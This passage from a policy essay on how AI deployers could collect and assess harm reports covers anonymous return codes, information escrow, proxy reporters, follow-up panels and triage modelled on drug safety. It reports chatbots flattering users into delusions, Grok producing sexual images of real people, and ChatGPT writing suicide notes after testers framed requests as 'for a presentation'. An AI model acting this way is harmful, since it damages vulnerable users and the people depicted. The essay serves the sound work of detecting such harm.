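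AI interviewers can get people to write more. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with a person or an AI system. The AI system asked more than twice as many questions and drew about 65% more text. Only the students it interviewed skipped any questions, but in a harm report, skipping a question would be better than giving up. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), participants who found a sensitive question uncomfortable often didn't tell the AI interviewer but mentioned it in a survey afterwards, so an AI interviewer can miss their discomfort and keep asking.

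All of this concerns ordinary respondents and patients, and people hurt by a chatbot may react differently. ChatGPT repeatedly assured Chad Nicholls that his discovery was real, so he would have good reason to distrust another chatbot from the same company. Someone who depends on an AI companion might confide too easily in the interviewer and start to treat it as a replacement.

The default should probably be a plain form, with a chatbot or human interviewer available to people who prefer one. The chatbot should have no name or face, ask a few questions, remind people that they can skip any of them, and never comment on whether their account is true. The interview could end with a written question about whether there was anything they didn't want to tell the chatbot.

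### Anonymous reports with a return code

In the survey behind *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than identifying details. Many people who are ashamed of what happened to them may therefore be willing to describe it if they can stay anonymous.

People who are ashamed to report a harm can use a reference code instead of a name, and the same code can let them return to their report. The reporter opens a page that doesn't require her to sign in and writes her account. The system stores it without her network address and shows her a randomly generated code only once. An analyst who needs to know more leaves a question under that code. When she comes back and enters the code, she can read the question, answer it if she wishes, and see what the company has done so far.

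The code that opens an anonymous report has to be long. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if the system held 10,000 reports, one guess in a hundred would open someone's report. Twelve characters drawn from a set of 32 letters and digits would cut the chance to about one in 100 trillion. The person reporting will need to write the code down, and the system can't replace a lost code without knowing who they are.

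Many reporters won't come back. In Simms and colleagues' trial, counsellors reached only about two-thirds of the people referred to them, even though they had contact details. A deployer that has to wait for the reporter to return should expect to do worse. It should ask its most important questions on the first visit and tell the reporter when to check for a reply.

#### The problem of transcripts

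The chat history is often the best evidence of what the product did, but it can also identify the person more reliably than a name, because months of conversation are likely to mention a workplace, a street and the names of children.

One solution is to let the reporter paste in a few passages after removing private details. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested a chatbot interviewer that points out sensitive details after the interview and helps the person edit them. Short extracts can mislead, though, especially when the harm grew over weeks.

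The other solution lets the reporter sign in and share her conversations as on the ordinary form, but the system leaves her name and email address out of the report. Analysts see the transcript and the model version but not the account. Engineers could still trace the report to her, so the deployer should call it confidential and use "anonymous" only for reports it cannot trace.

Anonymity also makes reports harder to count. Five anonymous reports of the same rare harm could come from five people, from one person who lost her code and filed again each time, or from someone with a grudge. The difference matters little for a common fault but could affect whether a deployer investigates a rare one. The best compromise may be to let people start anonymously and add a transcript or contact address once they have seen how the company treats them.

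### Information escrow

Some people would report if they knew they weren't the only one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed a system for them, using sexual harassment as a main example. The blog Women in Astronomy (2014) explains the problem the system was meant to solve. The first person to accuse a harasser suffers the strongest attacks and can't be sure that anyone will support her. People who come forward later are accused of copying her. So each person may wait for someone else to go first.

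In an escrow, a victim gives her complaint to an intermediary that both sides trust, with instructions to forward it only if at least one more person complains about the same harasser. The intermediary keeps the complaint sealed until a second one arrives, then sends both to the authorities together, so neither person has to be the first to report to them. Marginal Revolution's *Conditional assurance contracts for reporting sexual assault* (2014) describes Callisto, an escrow system that a nonprofit was then building for reporting sexual assault on US campuses.

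For AI products, a match has to be defined more narrowly than two reports naming the same product, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would get a second report almost immediately. Both reports might have to involve the same companion character, for example, or the same kind of harm after the same update. If the definition is too narrow, reports of a rare harm may never match.

Waiting for a second report also has a cost. If n people come to harm and each independently files a report with probability q, the chance of at least two reports is

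1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose a companion character harms ten people, and each has a 10% chance of reporting directly. The deployer then has a 65% chance of hearing from at least one. Escrow holds each report until a second person files a matching one. If it doubled each person's chance of reporting to 20%, the chance of a match would be 62%, slightly worse than with no escrow. If it tripled each person's chance to 30%, the chance of a match would be 85%. Escrow for a rare harm is worthwhile only if it makes people much more willing to come forward. Ayres and Unkovic argue that it would, but their case is theoretical.

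It would also be wrong to seal a report that a chatbot encouraged someone to kill himself. The intermediary could immediately tell the deployer the type of harm, the product and the month, and hold back only the name and the personal account until a second report arrives, since the deployer would lose very little by waiting for those.

Escrow seems best suited to harms caused by an individual misusing the product. If a boy has used an app to make sexual images of several girls in his school, each girl may dread being the first to name him. Once two reports named him, both could go to the school and the police, but the app's maker would learn of the problem from the first report.

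### Reports through a trusted outside body

A third option is to put an organisation between the reporter and the deployer. She tells her story to a charity, a helpline or a support group such as the Human Line Project. A trained person there writes a summary that leaves out her identity, checks it with her and sends it to the deployer. The deployer sends any questions back through the organisation. If the deployer needs a transcript, the organisation can give her a case number to enter in her own account, so that she releases the conversations herself and the organisation's staff never have to read them.

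The organisation can also offer help, which a deployer's safety team is poorly equipped to do. In the Zimbabwean trial, the research team referred people who disclosed severe violence to the Musasa Trust, a local charity. To protect confidentiality, the team gave them the charity's hotline number instead of having the charity call them. A deployer that refers people to a helpline should do the same, since a violent partner could answer an unexpected call.

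Fraudsters also target people who are ashamed of what happened to them. In October 2026, at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics, a firm that had offered help to victims of sextortion, which is blackmail over sexual images. The FTC accused the firm of misleading victims into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A deployer should therefore name the organisations it works with on its own reporting page, make clear that their help is free, and check periodically that they still respond.

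The table sets the designs beside a confidential report, in which the user signs in and the deployer hides her identity from its analysts.

| Design | Who can identify the reporter | Transcripts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous report with return code | Nobody, unless her account gives her away | Only what she pastes in | She may never come back |
| Confidential report from an account | A few of the deployer's staff | Complete, with her consent | She has to trust the deployer |
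| Information escrow | The intermediary | Usually after a match | A lone report may stay sealed |
| Outside body | The body's staff | She releases them separately | Slow, and dependent on the body's funding |

A deployer that can afford only one of these should probably choose the return code, because it is cheap and requires the least trust. Large deployers have little excuse for not adding the confidential report and at least one outside body.

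### Relatives and doctors as reporters

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, whom none of these designs would have reached. She was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst. In the autumn of 2024, her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, which they attributed to her job search. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist had not known she was suicidal.

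Rottenberg had confided in ChatGPT, which was playing a therapist called Harry. Her parents learned this months later, when a friend asked to see her laptop and found a conversation nearly 1,800 pages long. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but the log can't show whom Rottenberg would have told without a chatbot.

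Rottenberg's family couldn't have reported the harm while she was alive, because they didn't know that a chatbot was involved. Proxy reporters are often in this position. They can see that somebody has stopped sleeping or left a job, and roughly when, but may know nothing about the conversations. A doctor may know the diagnosis and treatment dates but not know about the chatbot either. Therapists could ask every patient whether they talk to an AI system about their problems. Rottenberg might not have answered truthfully, but other patients would.

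OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI can see these conversations, but it usually can't tell which of those people later came to harm, while a relative or doctor can.

A form for reporting harm to someone else should ask what the reporter saw, when it happened and how they know the person used the product. "I found the messages", "she told me" and "I'm guessing" are all useful answers. Relatives already write to the Human Line Project, so some will complete such a form if a deployer offers one.

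Consent is the hard part of reporting on another person's behalf. A living adult should decide whether anyone opens her chat history. A proxy can still describe what he saw without her agreement, and the deployer can record it, but the deployer shouldn't tell him whether she has an account. Some people who present themselves as worried husbands will be controlling ones trying to read their wives' messages. If the proxy thinks it's safe, he can pass her a link through which she can describe what happened herself or refuse. Doctors also have a duty of confidentiality, and can send the patient's age range, diagnosis and dates without a name.

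Parents can usually agree on behalf of a young child. But a teenager may have told the chatbot about something the parent did, so the deployer should ask for the teenager's agreement separately where it can.

A user who has died can't be asked what happened, so the deployer should first stop any automatic deletion of their conversations as soon as a relative reports the death and provides some proof. The deployer can decide later whether the family may read them, since that depends on the law and on what the dead person would have wanted. It can investigate the conversations itself without showing them to the family, and the terms of service could give it permission in advance. Rottenberg's parents had to rely on a friend's curiosity and access to a laptop to find the conversations.

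### Fabricated images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

People shown in fabricated images have the least control over whether the harm happens, since they never used the product. A large-scale example began in late 2025, when users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress real people in photos or put them in sexual poses on request. It became a public scandal in January 2026. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, ordinary photos people had posted online were enough. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

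Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk assessments X had published under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". When Ofcom opened an investigation in January, X pointed the BBC to a statement threatening consequences for users who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom was still issuing updates on that investigation in October, and the European Commission had not finished its own in December.

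A woman whose intimate images are shared without her consent needs them removed quickly. In the United States she can use the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025 and also covers digital forgeries. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to give people a way to request removal, and to delete the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

A removal request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act can't be anonymous, because it must include enough information for the platform to contact the person in the image (National Law Review). Playboy, for example, asks for a signature, the location of the image, a statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details (*Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*). It also accepts requests from an authorised representative, such as a friend or a lawyer, so the person in the image doesn't have to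 deal with the company.

Enforcement so far appears to have been mainly warnings. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including X, to remind them of the law, then opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It later sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn pictures of clothed people into nude ones. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises people to complain if a platform hasn't acted after 48 hours.

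The law's remedy covers one image and its exact copies. A user can still generate a new image from the same photo in a few seconds. Only a change to the product can prevent that, so a deployer should also treat every removal request for an AI-made image as a harm report, without asking the person who sent it to fill out a second form.

After removing the image, the system would send the harm team a copy of the request without her name and contact details. The team could use a digital fingerprint of the image to search the product's records for the instruction that produced it, and then test whether similar wording still works. Few staff would need to look at the image, and the page should tell her so before she sends the link.

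## Harms that appear late or build up slowly

Spontaneous reporting works badly for harms that build up slowly. A woman who finds a fabricated sexual image of herself knows at once that something has happened, but a man who spent a year talking to an AI companion may notice only afterwards that his friends have stopped calling. He may also have lost a job or moved house that year, so the companion is only one possible cause. If he has closed his account, he no longer sees a report button. The deployer may have replaced the model and deleted his conversations, leaving an analyst little to check.

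Some slow harms are too small for any one person to report. Sharma and colleagues point out that minor distortions can compound, although privacy restrictions limited their analysis to single transcripts. If a million users each lost a little sleep or a few friendships, each would think they had just had a bad year. Finding such a harm requires asking the same people the same questions more than once.

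### What happened with DES

From 1940 to 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. They continued after studies in the 1950s showed that it didn't work, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. Between 5 and 10 million American mothers and children were exposed. Some of the daughters developed clear cell adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix, in their teens or early twenties.

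Hardly anyone could have reported this. The daughters had never taken the drug themselves, and their mothers had taken it many years earlier. Doctors at first attributed the daughters' bleeding to irregular periods.

Until 1966, Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50, but over the next three years its gynaecologists treated several young women for it. In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) compared each of eight patients with four healthy young women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and the association between the drug and the cancer was statistically significant. The FDA soon told doctors not to prescribe DES in pregnancy, though some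 European doctors continued until 1978.

Eight cases were enough because this cancer was almost unknown in young women. The FDA's *Postapproval Pregnancy Safety Studies* (2026), a guide for drug companies, advises that case reports are most useful when the outcome rarely occurs without the drug. Insomnia, debt and divorce are common without chatbots, so a few cases at one clinic would not stand out.

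DES also caused common problems, which took much longer to measure. By the age of 45, 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of unexposed women, and 53% had given birth prematurely, compared with 18%. These figures came out in 2011, forty years after the cancer study. A doctor with an infertile patient had no reason to suspect a drug her mother once took, so researchers could find the difference only by comparing exposed and unexposed women over time.

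Long-term follow-up was a poor way to detect the cancer itself. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed it, and researchers who followed 4,500 of them from 1978 to 1992 saw three cases, according to the National Cancer Institute. A deployer therefore needs spontaneous reports to detect rare and striking harms, and active follow-up to detect harms that look like ordinary misfortune.

Missing records made all of this harder. Manufacturers had sold DES under dozens of names, doctors had retired or died, and the institute says that in most cases it may be impossible to confirm whether a woman took it. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) used cancer registries to compare women born from 1947 to 1971 with women born earlier. This method needs no individual records, but most women in the later group were never exposed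 to DES, which dilutes any effect.

### How medicine researchers follow patients

Medicine has several systems for detecting harms without waiting for someone to report them. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* (2019), a review of 69 studies in 26 countries, describes most of the schemes in the table.

| Scheme | Who joins | Who answers, and when | What they are asked |
|---|---|---|---|
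| Prescription-event monitoring (England) | Usually about 10,000 of the first patients to get a new drug, found through national prescription records | The family doctor, usually 6 to 12 months after the first dose | Every significant medical event in the patient's notes |
| Cohort event monitoring (World Health Organization) | Patients enrolled by health workers when they are treated | Often the patient, after a set interval, at a clinic, by phone or at home | Any new event since treatment began |
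| Lareb Intensive Monitoring (Netherlands) | First-time users, mostly found through pharmacies | The patient, through web questionnaires at set times | Adverse events and how they use the drug |
| Pregnancy registries (United States) | Women who took a drug while pregnant, and ideally some who didn't, before the outcome is known | The mother and her doctors, then the baby's doctor | Doses and dates, other risks, the birth and the baby's health |

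In prescription-event monitoring, doctors list events such as new diagnoses, hospital referrals and unexpected improvements, whether or not they suspect the drug caused them. This helps with delayed harms because analysts can later find a connection that neither the doctor nor the patient saw.

Many people don't reply to follow-up requests. In prescription-event monitoring, doctors return about half of the forms. A newer version, which has a longer form but pays doctors a modest fee, has a median response rate of 64%. Pregnancy registries track most births but lose families later. *Enrollment and Retention in 34 United States Pregnancy Registries* (Bird, Gelperin and colleagues, 2017) found that the median registry completed its planned follow-up for 90% of infants in the first four weeks, 75% at one to five months and 57% at six months or more. Long-term follow-up therefore tends to be least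 complete when a delayed harm would appear.

Registries can also be very small. The median one had enrolled 36 pregnancies, while the manufacturer had received spontaneous reports of 450 exposed pregnancies worldwide. We can't calculate a rate of harm from those reports because they don't show how many women took the drug, but for a rarely used drug they may be most of the evidence.

The best direct comparison of the two methods comes from England. *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed ("black triangle") drugs* (Martin, Kapoor and colleagues, 1998) examined prescription-event monitoring forms for ten new drugs, on which family doctors had recorded 3,045 suspected reactions. The doctors said they had sent only 275 of these (9%) to the national Yellow Card scheme, even though they were supposed to report every suspected reaction to a new drug. They had reported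 26 of the 81 reactions that were both serious and missing from the drug's official product information, so active follow-up picked up 55 that they hadn't reported.

The true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller, because the figures rely on doctors' memories and cover only doctors who returned the form. The doctors had already suspected the drug in all these cases. The study shows that asking people recovers harms they noticed but didn't report, which is easier than finding harms they never connected with the product.

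### Studies that have followed chatbot users

Researchers have followed chatbot users for up to a year. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 155 of 183 participants completed a 21-day experiment, and 133 of those answered another survey four weeks later. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomised study that measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

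Longer studies have varied in how many participants they retained. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) recontacted 149 people from a paid survey panel after a year, and 114 (77%) replied. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 (37%) responded again about a year later. A deployer following up with ordinary customers should probably plan for the lower rate.

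Zhang and colleagues received replies from 439 people, 108 of whom had stopped using Character.AI, so former users can be reached, at least when someone has kept their contact details.

Zhang and colleagues also found an effect too small for anyone to report. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Through this route, a user whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being. Spending less time with other people in person appeared to explain most of the link between chatbot use and well-being. But the researchers measured in-person time and later chatbot use in the same survey, so people may instead have turned to the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends.

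A company can ask such questions inside its own product. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, answered single questions in the app about sleep, relationships and grandiosity (an inflated view of oneself), at the start and again in week four. Most of the researchers worked for the company that makes Ash, and there was no comparison group, so the study is better evidence that users will answer these questions than that the product is safe.

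All these studies are too small to detect rare harms. Even if a study of 439 people found no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 150, by the rule of three.

### A follow-up panel for an AI product

A deployer could build a panel by inviting a random sample of new users when they sign up. It should choose new users because a sample of existing users would miss everyone who had already quit, including people who quit because they were harmed. Users who agree to take part would answer a short questionnaire when they join and again after one, three, six and twelve months. The deployer should send the questionnaire by email or text message, since people who have deleted the app won't see questions inside it.

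The questionnaire should ask about members' lives in the same words each time, so that changes show up. For example:

- **Sleep:** "On a typical night last week, how many hours did you sleep?"
- **Relationships:** "On how many days last week did you spend time in person with a friend or relative?"
- **Money:** "In the past month, have you borrowed money, left a job or made an unusually large purchase or investment?"
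- **Beliefs:** "Do you hold an important belief that people close to you think is false?"
- **Other events:** "In the past month, have you been in hospital, ended a relationship, or started or stopped a medicine?"

The last question is adapted from prescription-event monitoring and would identify cases like the man who stopped his medication. Some people will answer "yes" to the question about beliefs because of political or religious disagreements, so a single "yes" is weak evidence of harm, but a rise in "yes" answers after three months of use might indicate harm.

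People in a spiral may stop answering or answer badly. Each member could therefore name a friend or relative when they join, who would receive the same questions about them. Members would give this permission while well and could withdraw it at any time. The deployer should record when a member withdraws permission, because it could be an early sign that something is wrong.

#### When users leave

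A deployer that asks departing users whether the product harmed them could also ask permission to write to them in three months and again in a year, since many won't yet know whether it did. The deployer should store the contact address separately from the old account and delete it after the last message.

Former users can also start a report themselves, years later if necessary, through the public form that works without a sign-in.

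A deployer that discovers a delayed harm should tell the people who may have been exposed. A US task force on the drug DES recommended that doctors personally notify every patient to whom they had given it, which was a huge job with paper records. A deployer could notify former users in an afternoon, but only those who had agreed to leave an address.

### How large the panel has to be

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and harms 1 in 1,000 of them within six months. The deployer wants a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, since a single case could be a mistake or a coincidence. The expected number of cases must then be about 6.3, so the deployer needs about 6,300 replies at six months.

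The deployer has to enrol 10,500 people if 60% of members are still replying by then, or about 17,000 if the reply rate is 37%, as in Zhang and colleagues' study.

This assumes that harmed people are as likely to reply as everyone else, which is doubtful. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, people who replied after a year were older and less impulsive than those who didn't, and less likely to have reported a mental health condition at the start. If only 30% of harmed members reply, the panel of 10,500 would yield about three cases instead of six. The chance of seeing at least three cases would fall from 95% to about 61%, and the measured rate would be half the true rate.

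The deployer could phone a random sample of the members who stopped replying. In this example, 400 calls would reach fewer than one harmed person on average, too few to correct the rate directly. The calls would still show whether these members sleep worse or see fewer people than those who reply. If they do, the deployer should treat its estimate as too low. The FDA asks pregnancy registries to report the proportion of participants with missing outcomes, and a deployer should do the same.

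These numbers also assume a harm that never happens for any other reason. Suppose instead that the harm is a psychiatric hospital stay, that 2 in 1,000 similar people would have one in six months anyway, and that the chatbot raises this to 3 in 1,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each of two groups needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

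replies, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.003 and 0.002, n is about 39,000. At a 60% reply rate, the deployer would have to enrol 65,000 people in each group. If one person in five accepts the invitation, that means 650,000 invitations in all, which is practical for a product with 10 million users but impossible for a small company.

Detecting a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users would take about 630,000 replies, even if the harm had no other cause. For harms that rare, a deployer has to rely on spontaneous reports and statistical methods for finding unusual patterns in them.

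### Finding a comparison group

A panel without a comparison group can cause needless alarm. Among participants who stayed in the *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* panel, the share reporting a mental health condition rose from 47% to 68% in a year. AI use might have contributed, but people may also have received a long-needed diagnosis or become more willing to mention one.

Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't solve this, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Drug researchers call the same problem confounding by indication. Patients who take a medicine are often sicker than those who don't, so the medicine can appear to cause the illness.

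Random assignment is the best way to tell whether a feature caused a later harm, and deployers can readily use it because they often release new features to some users before others. If a deployer picks the first group at random and follows panel members in both groups, a later difference in sleep or hospital stays is probably due to the feature. Deployers will resist doing this for every feature, since the second group would have to wait six months for something competitors may already offer. Random assignment is most worthwhile for changes that could affect attachment or belief, such as longer memory or a warmer personality. It measures only the effect of the feature being released. To measure the effect of the whole chatbot, a deployer would need to include people who don't use it.

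When random assignment isn't possible, researchers can compare each member's later answers with their first questionnaire, though this is weaker evidence. If someone was already sleeping four hours a night when they joined, the chatbot didn't cause that sleep loss.

### Version histories and stored conversations

To investigate a delayed harm, a deployer may need its record of model versions and settings from years earlier. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) studied distress in user communities after companies changed their AI companions. It compiled 30 such changes, including the removal of a model that users regarded as a friend. Outsiders have to piece these changes together from public information.

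The deployer's own record contains no conversation text, so keeping it for years is reasonable. The deployer should also keep the old models in working order so that investigators can test them. A deployer that rents its model from another company can't do that alone and should ask for it in the contract.

Conversations are harder to keep because they are so private. The deployer should set the storage period by adding up the expected delays between a conversation and a report. If a harm takes six months to develop, and people need another six to recognise it and three to report it, the conversations have to be kept for at least 15 months. Deleting them after 30 days would remove nearly all of the relevant ones. No storage period will cover every harm. For example, US military medical records are kept for 25 years, but the cancer risk for DES daughters stayed elevated into their forties and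 fifties.

Keeping everyone's conversations for 15 months would put millions of people at risk to investigate harm to a few. Thieves could steal the conversations, courts could order the deployer to hand them over, and a controlling partner might find them. The deployer should keep conversations that long only for panel members who separately agree to it and for anyone who has filed a report. Other users could choose to keep an encrypted archive that only they can open, and release it to the deployer with a report. A user who lost the key would also lose the evidence.

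Deployers should delete all of a user's data if the user wants that. Before deleting the account, the deployer could offer the user a short file listing the dates they used the product and the versions they had. If the user suspects a harm two years later, they can attach the file to a report, even though the deployer has kept no data about them.

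## Sorting reports, answering reporters and correcting the product

A deployer can receive a report of harm and still fail to act on it. When Allan Brooks sent OpenAI a detailed account of severe psychological harm, the company handled it as a question about settings and replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

### Serious and unexpected harms

Drug companies sort reports by how bad the outcome was and whether it is already a known side effect. They can judge both before anyone knows whether the drug was to blame. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a reaction is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a new or longer hospital stay, a lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. Other important medical events, such as drug dependency, can count if the patient might need treatment to prevent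 one of these outcomes.

A reaction is unexpected if the drug's labelling doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. If the label mentions only hepatitis, for instance, death of liver tissue is still unexpected.

A company has to send the FDA any report that is serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving it. It must also investigate promptly and pass on new information within another 15 days. If it can't get more details, it should keep a record of how it tried. It sends other reports in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year.

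Much of this would work for a chatbot. The rules define disability as "a substantial disruption of a person's ability to conduct normal life functions", which could describe someone who has stopped sleeping and left his job. But the rules list only medical outcomes, so a deployer would have to add others, such as ruinous financial loss, violence and sexual images of real people. The deployer would also need to publish a list of known harms, because without one every serious report would count as unexpected.

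The FDA's fifteen-day deadline is too long for some AI harms. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users and withdrew it within a week. The FDA deadline is also for informing a regulator, which doesn't help a reporter who is in danger today. A deployer could reasonably aim to read a report within an hour if somebody seems to be in immediate danger, within a day if the harm is otherwise serious, and within two weeks in all other cases.

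When a deployer first sorts reports, it should leave aside the question of whether its chatbot caused the harm. The US rules cover any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". A first report seldom contains good evidence of cause, so a deployer that began with that question could dismiss most serious reports. Under the US rules, submitting a report also doesn't have to be an admission that the drug did harm. A deployer's lawyers may want similar wording before they let staff mark anything as "serious".

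### Judging the chatbot's part in a harm

When assessors judge whether a drug caused a suspected reaction, many use a six-category scheme from UMC, the centre in Uppsala, Sweden, that supports the World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme. An invented report shows how the categories might apply to a chatbot.

A 34-year-old woman writes that she talked to a chatbot for about five hours a night, and that it told her she had solved a famous physics problem. In the second week she started taking an antidepressant, a type of drug that can trigger mania. In the third week she almost stopped sleeping, and in the seventh she went into hospital with mania. There she stopped using the chatbot, her doctors changed her medication, and she recovered within a month.

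| Category | Main criteria | When the invented report would belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement after stopping, and a specific, recognised event; if necessary, the problem returns on restarting | Probably never, since mania has many causes |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, improvement after stopping | She never took the antidepressant, had no other likely cause, and improved after giving up the chatbot |
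| Possible | Reasonable timing, but something else could also explain it | As she wrote it |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a connection improbable, and other causes are plausible | She first used the chatbot the day before she went into hospital |
| Conditional | Assessors need more information and are looking for it | The deployer is waiting for permission to read her conversations |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it | She reported anonymously, left out the dates and never came back |

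Her report is serious because she was hospitalized, but the chatbot's role is only "possible". The antidepressant could also explain the mania, and her recovery doesn't help separate the two possible causes because both changed at the same time. UMC advises assessors to start with "possible" or "probable", check the criteria, and move up or down a step if the case doesn't fit.

Assessors of chatbot reports can have evidence that drug assessors lack, because the transcript shows what the product did and when. If the chatbot was praising her theory before she lost sleep, the case against it is stronger. If she arrived with the delusion fully formed, the chatbot can't have started it but may have made it worse. UMC acknowledges that its scheme can't measure how much a drug contributed to an event. This limitation matters a lot for chatbots, which may often worsen an existing illness. A deployer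 could add a separate field for whether the product seems to have started, worsened or prolonged the problem.

Nobody should ask the woman to go back to the chatbot to see whether she becomes ill again. But some people will go back on their own, and the deployer should ask about that when it follows up.

Staff shouldn't close a report just because the cause is uncertain. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a signal usually takes more than one case report. Several "possible" cases that share an unusual detail might justify an investigation even though none would alone.

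### Duplicates and false reports

The woman in the example, her sister and her doctor might all report the same hospital stay. US drug rules require a company to use the same case number for a first report and every follow-up. A deployer should likewise group the three reports under one number but keep the full text of each, because the sister may be the only one who remembers when the sleeplessness began.

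Anonymous reports are harder to match. When analysts can't tell whether two came from the same person, they should record a range, such as "between four and six people".

Some reports will be deliberately false. A competitor or a group of users angry that the deployer retired a favourite model might send them. Warning signs include nearly identical wording, a burst of reports from new accounts, and quotations that don't appear in the deployer's logs. None of these is proof. A support group may give its members a template, and a single news story can lead many people to recognise the same harm on the same day.

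Conversation logs are probably the best way to check a report, as long as the deployer still has them and the reporter agrees to a search. Deployers can often use them to confirm that a conversation took place, whereas a drug company can't confirm that a patient swallowed a pill.

A report can also identify a real fault in a product even when the details about the reporter are false. CCDH tested OpenAI's reporting form using an invented 13-year-old, Mimi from Dublin. The researchers had also sometimes told ChatGPT that a request was "for a presentation" to get it to answer. A fraud filter might have rejected all 20 reports, even though ChatGPT had written fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets. A deployer should treat such reports as evidence of a fault but leave them out of its count of people harmed.

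### What language models can sort

Language models can translate reports, flag possible duplicates, and pick out dates and any mention of a hospital or a threat to life. They can also look for harms that nobody has reported. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI to find faults in a model's behaviour from their effect on users. In one example, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was, and the assistant confidently described a different earthquake. OpenAI suggests that this approach can help identify faults that its written rules for model behaviour cover less well. It would suit harm reports, which often concern a chatbot that broke no rule.

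The user in that example questioned the assistant's answer several times, which must have made the fault easier to find. A user who is delighted with a false discovery doesn't raise such questions, so the conversation lacks that clue.

Even an accurate model will miss some serious reports, and the deployer may not find out. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a week and 100 of them are serious. A model catches 95% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Staff then read 590 reports instead of 10,000, but five serious reports are among the 9,410 that nobody reads. If staff check a random 500 of those, they have only about a 24% chance of finding any of the five.

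A better test is to plant old serious reports in the queue, with the details changed, and see how many the model flags. Some should have a cheerful or confused tone, because those are the easiest to miss.

The sorting model may also share the product's weaknesses. If the model that agreed with a user's theory also sorts his report, it may rate the report as unremarkable. Brooks escaped his delusion with help from another company's chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). That is one case, and starting a fresh conversation may have mattered more than switching models. Sorting reports with a different developer's model would still be sensible if the deployer can do it without exposing users' private reports to another company.

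A person should read every report that might be serious and make any decision to close it. A person should also write the replies to anyone who is grieving or frightened. Brooks had good reason to suspect that nobody had read his messages.

### The people who read the reports

Some of OpenAI's first reports of chatbot delusions looked like fan mail. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The writers felt that ChatGPT understood them better than anyone they knew, and believed it was revealing deep truths to them. Because these emails weren't complaints, a system that sorted messages by how unhappy they sounded would have put them at the bottom.

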